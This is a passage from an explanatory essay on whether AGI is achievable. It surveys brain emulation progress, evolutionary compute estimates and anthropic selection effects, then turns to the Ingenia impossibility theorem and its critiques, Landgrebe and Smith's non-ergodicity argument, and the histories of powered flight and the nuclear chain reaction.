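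Emulation still requires some understanding, because someone has to decide which details to record and recognise when the simulation is going wrong. Above all, the plan assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that engineers need not simulate anything below some level of detail. Computers have this property, since one can predict what a program will do from its logic without tracking the currents in the chip, but turbulent fluids lack it because the smallest eddies affect the largest. If brains resemble turbulent fluids in this respect, emulation is infeasible. Most of the workshop's participants guessed that the right level lay somewhere between networks of spiking cells and the chemical concentrations inside each cell. Two of them suspected that early emulations might have to represent individual protein complexes.

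Sandberg and Bostrom thought in 2008 that brain emulation had an advantage because researchers could measure how far they were from success, which nobody could do for other routes to AI. An emulation project can count the neurons it has mapped and compare its simulation with a living animal.

### How far emulation has got

By that measure, the project has made much progress with small animals but has hardly begun with large ones. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the field seventeen years after the roadmap.

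| Animal | Neurons in the map | Extent of the map | What simulations reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system, from about ten individuals | Some basic behaviours, in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole adult brain | Responses of neurons and circuits involved in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 120,000 | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with 523 million synapses | Patches of cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
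| Human | About 16,000 cells, of which people have fully checked 104 neurons | One cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain | Tests of whether computers can handle the scale, with very simplified neurons |

None of these simulations is a faithful emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues explain the difference with the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there wasn't one, because it would work by the same internal causes as the brain. No existing brain model scored highly on all ten of the survey's dimensions, and some required features were missing from every model.

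The worm is the most discouraging case. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, and four decades later nobody has a validated emulation of its 302 neurons. The diagram shows which cells connect, but mostly leaves out the molecules that determine how a connection behaves, and nobody can yet reliably work out a cell's function from its structure. Recordings of living animals could supply the missing data, but researchers have never recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing each one. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons and about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain, and are usually too slow to capture individual spikes. The models also largely omit neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole circuits respond.

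By the survey's estimate, a simple simulation of a mouse brain takes about 10^14 operations a second. A single modern graphics processor can perform that many, but the simulation needs one or two terabytes of memory and the processor has only 288 gigabytes. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the original worm diagram to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost more than $8 trillion, and the images would fill at least two billion terabytes.

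Whole brain emulation is therefore not yet a known method for building AGI. The procedure exists in outline, but researchers don't know which details of the brain they need to reproduce, which Zanichelli and colleagues treat as a central unsolved question. The slow progress is not strong evidence that the method will fail, since they estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it. Researchers also have a place to start, because experiments on worms, fish and flies could answer the open questions.

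### Running evolution again

Evolution produced general intelligence through random variation and the selection of variants that helped their owners reproduce. Nobody needed to understand how the result worked. An engineer could try to copy this process instead of the brain, by letting programs compete and making varied copies of the winners.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated what that would cost. They assumed 10^19 living insects with 10^5 neurons each, about as many as a fruit fly has, and multiplied the total by ten to allow for other animals. This gives 10^25 neurons alive at any time. The simplest useful model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second of simulated time. To get through a billion years of evolution in one year, the simulation has to run a billion times faster than life. The computer would then have to perform

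10^25 × 10^3 × 10^9 = 10^37 operations a second.

The estimate depends heavily on how detailed the neuron model is. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 floating-point operations per second, though the inputs they list put the low end nearer 10^34. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10^16.

Engineers wouldn't have to repeat all of evolution's work. Much natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and many mutations were of kinds that had always been lethal. Intelligence was often no advantage, because large brains use a lot of energy and slow learners get eaten before their learning is of any use. A well-designed search could reward intelligence directly. Shulman and Bostrom thought this might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25, but they couldn't tell which. They doubted that the reduction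 would be large enough to make the method practical.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. Her "evolution anchor" is the total computation done by nervous systems from the first animals with neurons to humans, which she put at about 10^41 operations. In September 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run had used about 5 × 10^26 operations, so the anchor is about 2 × 10^14 times as large. If the computing used in the largest run grew fivefold every year, it would reach the anchor in about 20 years, since 5^20 is roughly 10^14.

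The 20-year figure is arithmetic, not a forecast. If computing doubled each year, closing the gap would take about 48 years. At the rate Shulman and Bostrom cited for ordinary computers, a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, it would take 96. Epoch AI's estimate is a year old, but even a run ten times larger would shorten the 20 years by only about 17 months. A team able to run 10^41 operations would also have to design the world in which its programs competed and the test that determined which of them reproduced. Nobody knows how to do that well enough to be sure of producing intelligence. But AGI may need far less computation, because researchers may have much better ways of finding it than natural selection.

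### Seeing only the successes

The calculation assumes that a billion years on one planet is normally enough for intelligence to evolve. But whether intelligence evolves on nearly every planet with life or on only one in 10^1000, the inhabitants of any planet where it does evolve can look back and see that evolution produced them. This is an observation selection effect, in which the observers' existence filters the evidence they can see. Shulman and Bostrom argue that human evolution alone can't rule out that the evolution of intelligence was a freak accident.

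How much the filter matters depends on an unsettled question about probability, which they illustrate with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and puts people in separate numbered rooms, ten people for heads and a thousand for tails. You know this and find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all the people who exist. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1 per cent chance if it landed tails, so the odds are now 100 to 1 for heads.

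Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for whichever possibility contains more people like you. Tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads, so before you saw your room number, you should have favoured tails by 100 to 1. Finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms exactly cancels this preference, so heads and tails are equally likely.

Someone who accepts the self-indication assumption should favour easy evolution over the freak accident by a factor of 10^1000, since easy evolution would produce that many times more observers. No biological discovery could outweigh that factor, and many people are suspicious of learning so much about biology from so little evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that humans evolved favours neither possibility, because in both cases every civilisation finds that it evolved.

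Shulman and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence unaffected by the filter. Humans were bound to find intelligent animals among their own ancestors, but they could have existed without clever octopuses. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny, wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved memory, visual communication and the use of tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated from our line about 100 million years ago, are comparable to apes in some respects. If evolution produced this level of intelligence several times from such a simple start, getting that far was probably not very difficult.

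These animals are evidence only for the evolution of intelligence well below the human level. In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three explanations that fit this evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily. The step up from a crow or a chimpanzee may be very hard. Or the wormlike ancestor may, by luck, have had a kind of nervous system that evolution could easily extend, which all its descendants inherited. The lack of a second human-level species does little to show which explanation is right, because the first species to develop technology tends to fill the niche that another might have filled.

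The timing of intelligence on Earth gives a little more information about how hard it was to evolve. Earth has existed for about 4.5 billion years and should stay habitable for about another billion, so intelligence appeared roughly four fifths of the way through. Suppose it required *n* successive steps, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than a planet's habitable lifetime. On the rare planets where all *n* steps happen in time, they happen at roughly random times in the habitable period, so the chance that all of them fall in the first four fifths is 0.8^*n*. This is 21 per cent for seven steps and about two in ten billion for a hundred.

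So our arrival with a billion years to spare is strong evidence against a route with hundreds of lucky steps, but hardly any against a route with four or five. The same model makes it likely that at most one such step has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. That is consistent with Deutsch's view that programmers were missing a single great idea, but it doesn't limit how hard that idea might be, because the model allows a single step to be extremely improbable. Our late arrival is also evidence that intelligence was not very easy to evolve, since a civilisation would then probably have appeared much sooner.

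None of this affects whether AGI is possible in principle, because human intelligence exists however lucky its origin was. The selection effect weakens only the inference that intelligence must be easy to find. But engineers have existing neurons to study, which evolution lacked, so even if the first neuron was a one-in-a-trillion accident, they don't need to wait for another.

### What engineers can copy

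Critics can accept all of this and still reply that a brain shows what nature can make, which may be more than engineers can make. They are logically correct. Chalmers's confidence in engineers doesn't follow from the existence of brains, and neither does that of Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had argued from evolution to AI since the 1970s. But the critics need some reason to think that intelligence in particular is beyond engineering.

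A brain develops in a body that moves, gets hungry and bumps into things, so perhaps a copy of the brain alone would not be intelligent. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that only the brain and parts of the body need simulating, while Zanichelli and colleagues regard the question as open. Their best worm models already include a body and surroundings, however, and a human body is also a physical system, so embodiment makes the job larger but not different in kind. It could make the job much larger. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolving robots in the real world, where nobody can speed up time, might take millions of years. But they doubt that a close imitation of nature is the best place to evolve intelligence, since one could design surroundings that reward abstract reasoning.

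Another worry is that nobody can copy a brain accurately enough. Under the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no procedure can exactly copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. The physicist Niels Bohr suggested in 1932 that trying to trace what single atoms do in an animal's organs would kill the animal. Whether such limits prevent an outsider from scanning, copying and predicting a human brain is an unsolved scientific question, according to *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013). Turing mentioned the uncertainty principle as a possible difficulty in a 1951 radio talk that otherwise defended machine intelligence.

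The limits, if real, might rule out an accurate copy of a particular person's brain, but AGI doesn't require one, as Turing's example of the continuous device suggested. Aaronson also draws this distinction, as do Sandberg and Bostrom. They note that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences soon grow large and no simulation will match its original for long. People stay intelligent despite the noise in their brains, and an emulation could too.

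The most common reason for doubt is that the brain is so complicated, efficient and poorly understood. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that this is almost no evidence that powerful AI will be hard to build. He says the brain would look just as it does now even if AI were easy and needed only a simple artificial network ten times the brain's size. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal, and a childhood ten times longer would give predators more chances to kill the child. Natural selection, which was testing millions of animals anyway, would therefore favour clever, compact and intricate designs whether or not simple, wasteful ones could do the same work.

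His example is birds, which can soar without flapping, steer with great precision and take off from a branch. People built aeroplanes before they understood all of this and without reproducing most of it. In his account, engineers mainly needed an engine that produced about as much power for its weight as a bird's muscles. He suggests that the corresponding quantities for AI are the size of a network and the length of its training. A larger network wouldn't make every bad design work, but it would make a working design easier to find.

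Kokotajlo says a good objection based on the brain would have to show that AI needs some particular property of brains, and that researchers won't find out how to provide it soon after their networks are large enough. Efficient learning might be such a property. Humans learn from far less data than artificial networks do, and an AI that ran a company or commanded an army couldn't be allowed to make thousands of serious mistakes while it learned. Kokotajlo thinks one can build a good argument on this, although it didn't convince him. Bach's complaint about systems that have to train on the entire internet is similar.

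Kokotajlo's argument removes a bad reason for thinking that AGI is far away, but it gives only modest reasons for thinking that AGI is near. The brain would look the same even if AGI were very hard to build. He calls flight weak evidence because it is a single case, and he would like a proper survey of attempts to design something that nature had already made.

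## Formal arguments that no method can be found

Kokotajlo's argument does not rule out that AGI is very hard to build. Kalai imagined a situation in which an efficient program exists but finding it takes exponential resources. Someone who worries about this can accept everything we infer from universal computers and human brains about what is possible, and deny only that people can find the program.

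Encryption provides real examples of short, fast programs that certainly exist but that guessing will not find. A program that contains the right 128-bit key unscrambles a message almost instantly. Someone who has to guess the key faces 2^128 possibilities, and a machine that tried a trillion of them every second could need about ten billion billion years.

Intelligence may differ from a key because, if the brain runs a program, evolution has already found one. We could be in Kalai's situation only if evolution was extraordinarily lucky or carried out a search too large for engineers to repeat. The selection effect makes the luck hard to rule out. Kalai offered no proof that we are in this situation, but a group of cognitive scientists claims to have proved something close to it.

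### An engineer with perfect data

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by training it on examples of what people do. They make the job as easy as they can. Ingenia draws samples from a distribution *D* of pairs, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. The samples contain no errors or bias, unlike the text that companies collect from the internet. Ingenia may use any training method, including those not yet invented.

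Van Rooij and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that human thinking is a computation, so Ingenia also knows that a suitable program exists. They even assume that every candidate program runs fast. The only remaining difficulty is finding the right program, as in Kalai's speculation.

They call the task AI-by-Learning. Ingenia has room for a program of at most *K* bits, and has to find a program *A* of that size or smaller for which

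Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation drawn at random from *D* and written as a string of *n* binary digits, so *n* measures how complicated situations can be. *A*(*s*) is what the program does in that situation. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the smaller set of behaviours that a person might show in *s*. The symbol ∈ means "belongs to", so the left side is the probability that the program does something human-like.

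On the right, the vertical bars count the members of a set, so |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| is the probability that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like. The last term, ε(*n*), is the margin by which the program has to beat random choice. It may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Ingenia only has to succeed with probability δ(*n*), which may be just as small as the margin.

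Suppose that there are 1,000 possible behaviours, that ten of them are human-like in any given situation, and that situations are *n* = 100 digits long. Choosing at random is then right 1 per cent of the time. If a program has to beat chance by only 1/*n*², or one in 10,000, it passes by being right 1.01 per cent of the time. An AGI would have to do far better, so Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if finding even this program is infeasible, building an AGI must be too.

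### The proof

They call a problem tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. They claim that AI-by-Learning is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Those problems include the search for mathematical proofs that Gödel described to von Neumann. Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems lack fast methods, but most computer scientists believe they do, and the dispute over the theorem is not about that belief.

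The proof is a reduction. It shows that anyone who could solve one problem could use the solution to solve another that mathematicians already know to be hard. The hard problem here, called Perfect-vs-Chance, starts with a source of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* binary digits and *y* is a single binary digit, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some fast program of at most *k* bits predicts *y* from *x* every time, or no program of that size beats a coin toss by more than 1/2^(*n*^*c*), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. If *n* is 10,000 and *c* is one half, that margin is about 1 in 10^30.

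The problem is to decide which of the two is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, even though the two cases are so different. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue as follows.

1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance source and feed its pairs to the method, as though each *x* were a situation and each *y* were what a person did in it. There are only two behaviours, 0 and 1, so blind choice is right half the time.
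3. Test the resulting program on fresh pairs and count its correct answers. The method may succeed only occasionally, so repeat the process many times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect program exists, the method will almost certainly produce at least one program that clearly beats a coin toss. If the other case is true, nothing the method produces can do so. The best score therefore gives the answer to Perfect-vs-Chance.
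5. The whole procedure would be fast, but Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution. Ingenia therefore has no such method.

Van Rooij and colleagues named this result the Ingenia theorem. They describe the engineer's task as "possible in principle but provably infeasible", and quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. They therefore don't dispute that AGI is possible in principle, but they deny that anyone can find it, at least by learning from human data.

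Van Rooij and colleagues also draw conclusions about existing AI systems. Companies train these systems in a practical amount of time, so, they argue, the systems can't have solved an intractable problem and must differ from people in exponentially many situations, however impressive they look. They call these systems "decoys" and say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. They extend the argument to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because an engineer who could make and join the pieces quickly would have a fast method for building the whole.

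### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the second step of the proof, where the method receives pairs from a Perfect-vs-Chance source. This can be any source that a computer can sample quickly, and nothing connects its pairs to human behaviour. A method that learns very well from what people do might fail completely on these pairs. It then couldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so its existence would not lead to a contradiction.

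According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij and colleagues use *D* to mean human behaviour when they introduce the problem and any source when they prove the theorem. Their appendix requires the method to learn "regardless of the distribution". The proof can work with that requirement, but it then shows only that some easily computed functions are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

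He shows the problem by replacing AGI with something engineers have already achieved. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network to recognise what was in them. If "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels of ImageNet photographs" throughout the proof, every step works as well as before, because the proof never uses a fact about people. The proof would then imply that nobody can feasibly learn to label the photographs. The same kind of substitution would imply that nobody can learn the trivial task of telling dark images from bright ones.

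Van Rooij and colleagues allow that intractable problems may be solvable when situations are very simple. The ImageNet example still counts against their argument, because its images were not that simple. Each image the 2012 network took in had 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or about 1.2 million binary digits.

Guerzhoy thinks the underlying mistake is to treat worst-case hardness as if it applied to every case. A problem is hard in the worst case if no method is fast on all its instances, but many instances may still be easy. His example is a type of logic puzzle called SAT. Each puzzle is a list of conditions, such as "*A* is true or *B* is false or *C* is true", and the solver must determine whether some choice of true and false for the letters satisfies them all. A hundred letters allow 2^100 choices, and nobody has a method that is fast on every SAT puzzle.

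But the puzzle becomes easy if no condition mentions more than two letters. Suppose the conditions include "*A* or *B*" and "(not *B*) or *C*". If *A* is false, *B* has to be true, so *C* has to be true, and so on without any guessing. If this leads to a contradiction, the solver tries making *A* true, and if that fails too, there is no solution. In a condition with three letters, ruling out one possibility leaves a choice between the other two, so the guesses multiply. Someone who knew only that SAT is NP-hard couldn't tell whether a given puzzle was easy.

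Human behaviour is a particular source of data, and that data is highly structured. A record of people's chess moves obeys the rules of chess, and photographs of natural scenes have regularities that random dots lack. A learning system can exploit such structure if its design already favours the right kind of pattern, a built-in preference that researchers call an inductive bias. The 2012 network was convolutional, meaning that it looked for the same small features everywhere in an image, which suits photographs very well. Although no learning system is better than any other when averaged over every conceivable problem, nobody needs a system that works on all of them.

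Guerzhoy says that nobody has proved whether or not human behaviour is easy to learn, and that researchers may never discover inductive biases good enough for AGI. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable. They had argued that anyone who calls it inevitable needs a procedure that provably finds it in a realistic time. This part of their argument doesn't depend on the disputed step.

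Children suggest that human behaviour is not among the worst cases. After some years of watching and talking to other people, a child behaves like a human being far more than 1.01 per cent of the time. If no feasible method could learn from human behaviour, children couldn't do it either. A defender of the theorem could reply that evolution prepared the child's brain, and that engineers would first have to find an equivalent. That is true, but the theorem doesn't establish how hard finding one would be.

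Someone might try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable. People can follow almost any procedure with pen and paper, including encrypting a message with a secret key, and no machine could learn to predict the encrypted text from examples without the key. Guerzhoy replies that this failure isn't interesting, because an AGI wouldn't need to predict text that another person couldn't predict either. The task might also become much easier if the data included the person's working.

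Van Rooij and Guest repeated the theorem in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where they wrote that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. They don't respond to Guerzhoy there. In a footnote they allow that AI systems may predict what people do on narrow, well-defined tasks, but this doesn't resolve the ImageNet example, because the proof doesn't distinguish narrow tasks from broad ones and the 2024 paper explicitly applied it to perception. Unless someone supplies the missing link to human behaviour, the theorem doesn't show that AGI is unfindable. Kalai's possibility remains open, but the theorem adds no proof of it.

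### Landgrebe and Smith on systems nobody can model

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend the thesis of their 2022 book (revised in 2025) that AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue from the limits of mathematical modelling rather than from the theory of NP-hard problems. In their view, computers run algorithms and every algorithm implements a mathematical model, so no amount of computing power will reproduce what a system does if nobody can construct an adequate model of it. They think nobody can construct such a model of human beings, who are complex systems in a technical sense. Such systems evolve, never settle into equilibrium and respond differently in different contexts.

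The argument's central mathematical idea is non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average holding across a large group of players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins one round and loses one has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake, a loss of about 5 per cent a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

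The two averages soon differ widely. If an enormous number of people each start with £100 and play a hundred rounds, they will end with an average of about £13,150. A player who wins fifty rounds and loses fifty will have 52 pence. The average is high because a few extremely lucky players win huge sums, while almost everyone else is ruined.

Landgrebe and Smith apply this to training. Developers test a trained network on examples that were not used in training. A low error rate reliably predicts later performance only if the later examples come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that a non-ergodic process keeps producing situations from outside any distribution that developers have sampled. Since people and their surroundings are both non-ergodic, they conclude, no sample of human behaviour can ever be adequate.

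This argument has two gaps. First, a non-ergodic process can still be easy to model. The gamble is non-ergodic, but a few lines of code simulate it perfectly because its rules are known. Landgrebe and Smith reply that real complex systems aren't so simple. That is true, but then the obstacle is that nobody knows the rules, and non-ergodicity doesn't show that nobody can discover them. Second, the lack of a guarantee of success doesn't make failure certain. If the future differs from the training data, the usual guarantee no longer holds, but a network may still have learned something that applies to the new situations.

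In their reply to Deutsch, they argue mainly that nobody can find a way to build AGI, which is a more careful claim than the word "impossible" suggests. They reject his principle, but they also argue that it wouldn't help even if it were true. To simulate a brain, a computer needs the brain's starting state and the equations that govern it. By their count, that means describing roughly 10^26 interacting particles, along with surroundings that constantly exchange energy and information with them. Nobody can measure all this. They don't claim that a complex system is uncomputable "once known", and they accept that a brain might be simulable in principle even if the model is unobtainable in practice.

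Landgrebe and Smith treat a well-known theorem about neural networks in the same way. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a fairly simple network with enough units can match any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as one likes. Some people infer that a large enough network could be intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem proves only that suitable settings exist, and that training on limited data might never find them. They are right, and the theorem shares this limitation with Nash's proof about Hex.

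Landgrebe and Smith's estimate of what a simulation needs is less convincing. Engineers wouldn't have to track 10^26 particles if brains have the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom hope for, although nobody has shown that they do. Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one possible history of one brain and wouldn't predict an open environment. But we call people intelligent even though each has only one history and predicts the environment imperfectly.

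Landgrebe and Smith also discuss audits that found that popular tests exaggerate what AI systems can do, partly because test questions had leaked into the training data. They say this doesn't prove their thesis, because a faulty test doesn't show that an ability is absent, let alone that no machine will ever have it. They also acknowledge that models continue to improve on tests designed to prevent leaks. But they predict that machines will fail a test if developers can't train on it or tune their systems to it and its designers keep renewing it, because, in their view, machines can't cope with anything absent from their training material. Success on such tests would therefore count heavily against their thesis.

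### Whether a machine has to model a brain

Landgrebe and Smith assume in their book that human-level intelligence can be engineered only by emulating the human "neurocognitive system" in software. Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist at Smith's university, reviewed the first edition in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* and disputed both this assumption and their claim that such an emulation is impossible.

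Rapaport notes that "cannot" may mean either that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems or that no such method could exist. He thinks Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but offer evidence only for the first. Turing derived a contradiction to prove that no machine can solve certain problems, and Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof. They often write of "existing" mathematics or "known" types of model, which allows for unknown ones.

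Landgrebe and Smith considered whether a new kind of mathematics might be invented. They answered that it would have to be a greater advance than calculus, and that leading scientists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, had ruled it out. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. He observes that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it. Landgrebe and Smith also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but such a machine would violate established laws of physics, and nobody has named a law that AGI would violate. Their 2026 paper doesn't supply the missing proof. In it, they write that they "remain confident" that learning systems can't acquire models that stay reliable as the world changes.

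Rapaport's other criticism is that AGI doesn't require an emulation. As he uses the words, one system *simulates* another's behaviour if it produces the same results, and *emulates* it if it also gets them in the same way. For example, two programs can alphabetise a list of names by different steps, and each would then simulate the other without emulating it. AGI needs only results as good as a person's, and since people differ in ability, the target is a range of performance.

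Landgrebe and Smith reply that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system, because even a partial disturbance of the brain, such as intoxication, impairs that behaviour. This shows how much a brain depends on its own parts, but a machine built differently might not depend on the same parts. Deep Blue, for example, beat Kasparov at chess without a model of his brain. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that chess has fixed rules and conversation doesn't, so the question is whether a machine could also gain open-ended abilities without such a model.

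Landgrebe and Smith wrote in their book that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to give responses that suit any given conversation as a whole. Rapaport remarked in July 2023 that ChatGPT arguably gives such responses, although he doesn't think it understands what it is saying. If he is right about the responses, developers used training to achieve what Landgrebe and Smith had said was out of reach, without first writing down a theory of conversation. That is evidence against the assumption that engineers must understand an ability before they can reproduce it, but it isn't evidence that training will produce every human ability.

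Landgrebe and Smith also demand a very accurate model. They worry that a machine with an inadequate model of language might answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question, and they want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Rapaport replies that people under pressure also say the wrong thing, and that human drivers have accidents. People manage in a complicated world with incomplete knowledge of it. He also suggests that incompleteness may be necessary, since a system that took account of everything would be too overwhelmed to act. A balloonist predicting how a balloon will rise needs the temperature of the gas, and would only be distracted by the position of every atom.

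Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. The comparison works against their argument, but as a prediction it is too generous to AGI, because we know that rockets can reach the moon, while in 2023 nobody had shown that any method could produce AGI. Rapaport thought that combining trained networks with hand-written programs for common sense might help, and he presented this as a research project with an unknown outcome.

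Guerzhoy points out that nobody can prove mathematically that human behaviour is too hard to learn without first defining it mathematically, or at least defining some feature that makes it hard. A successful proof that no method for building AGI can be found would therefore need a definition that neither group has. Landgrebe and Smith think nobody can produce an adequate mathematical description of human behaviour. If they are right, it might indeed be impossible to find a method, but it would be very difficult to prove this in the way that van Rooij and colleagues tried to.

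## Technologies judged possible before anyone could build them

Rapaport's comparison between AGI and a trip to the moon is an argument from history. People have often been confident that a technology was possible before anyone could build it, as with powered flight, nuclear energy, error-correcting codes and fusion power. The grounds for confidence differed in each case, and so did what people still had to work out.

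### Powered flight

Birds showed that something heavier than air can fly. For centuries inventors also copied their design, building machines with flapping wings that never carried anyone far. The Italian physiologist Giovanni Borelli explained one reason in a 1680 book, which is that human muscles are far too weak to lift a person by flapping wings.

A bird's wings both hold it up and drive it forward. In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley sketched a machine with a fixed wing for lift and a separate mechanism for thrust. Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 flights in fixed-wing gliders in Germany in the 1890s, steering by swinging his body. In 1896 he lost control in a gust, fell and died.

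Wilbur Wright wrote to the Smithsonian Institution in May 1899 to ask for papers on human flight. He called it "possible and practicable" and "only a question of knowledge and skill", though he had little of either at the time. He and his brother Orville thought control was the main unsolved problem. They learned to roll a glider by twisting its wings and to pitch it with a horizontal surface in front. In 1902 they added a movable rudder, because the twisted wings tended to swing the nose the wrong way.

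Their early gliders also produced much less lift than they had calculated. The formula engineers used was

lift = *k* × wing area × speed² × *C*

where *C* depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air, and *k* is a constant for air pressure. For pounds, square feet and miles per hour, most engineers set *k* at 0.005, a figure from the eighteenth century. From their own measurements the Wrights concluded that it was about 0.0033, and in late 1901 they built a wind tunnel and tested up to 200 small wings to find better values of *C*. The correction was large. If *C* is 0.5, a wing of 510 square feet at 30 miles an hour lifts about 1,150 pounds by the old constant and about 760 by the new one. The aeroplane they built in 1903 had wings of that size and weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot. On 17 December it flew four times, for 59 seconds at best.

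Nine days earlier, a machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian, had crashed into the Potomac for the second time. Its engine weighed about as much as the Wrights' and was more than four times as powerful, but its frame was weak and the pilot had little control. This counts somewhat against Kokotajlo's view that engineers had mainly been waiting for a good enough engine.

Very few people saw how close success was. After Langley's first crash, in October 1903, the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. He was right that flight was possible and was doing more than anyone to find the method, but his estimate was about twenty times too long.

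### The nuclear chain reaction

Physicists in 1933 knew from radioactivity that atomic nuclei hold enormous amounts of energy, but nobody knew how to get more energy out than they put in. Unlike the inventors of the airplane, who could watch birds fly, they had never seen anything on Earth release that energy quickly.

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most distinguished nuclear physicist of the time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The computer scientist Stuart Russell writes in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the problem then "went from impossible to essentially solved in less than twenty-four hours". In his account, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read a report of the speech in the *Times*, went for a walk and invented the nuclear chain reaction.

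Szilard's idea used the neutron, a particle that James Chadwick had discovered the year before. It has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could set off two more nuclei, and the number of neutrons would double at each step. After 81 doublings there would be about 2.4 × 10^24 neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium.

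Rutherford's claim was narrower than the famous phrase suggests. According to the *Times* report, reproduced in the physics blog Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he was discussing atoms bombarded with protons and said that "on the average" nobody could expect to gain energy this way. The post calls this perfectly reasonable, since producing the beam takes far more energy than the occasional hit releases. It also cites the historian John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might work and played the prospect down because he feared a terrible weapon. Jenkin's claim about his motive is hard to test, but the narrower reading of the speech doesn't depend on it.

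The timing is also uncertain. The BBC's *A Point of View* puts the newspaper report two weeks before Szilard's idea, and Szilard, writing in 1960, dated the idea only to the autumn of 1933.

The phrase "essentially solved" is a more serious problem, because Szilard did not know of any element that would behave as he needed. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, he suspected beryllium but found little support for a large research project. Beryllium gives off two neutrons when a fast enough neutron hits it, but the reaction uses up energy. The patent he applied for in 1934 also relied on particles made of several neutrons stuck together, which nobody had shown to exist. After testing other elements, he wrote to the British Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work.

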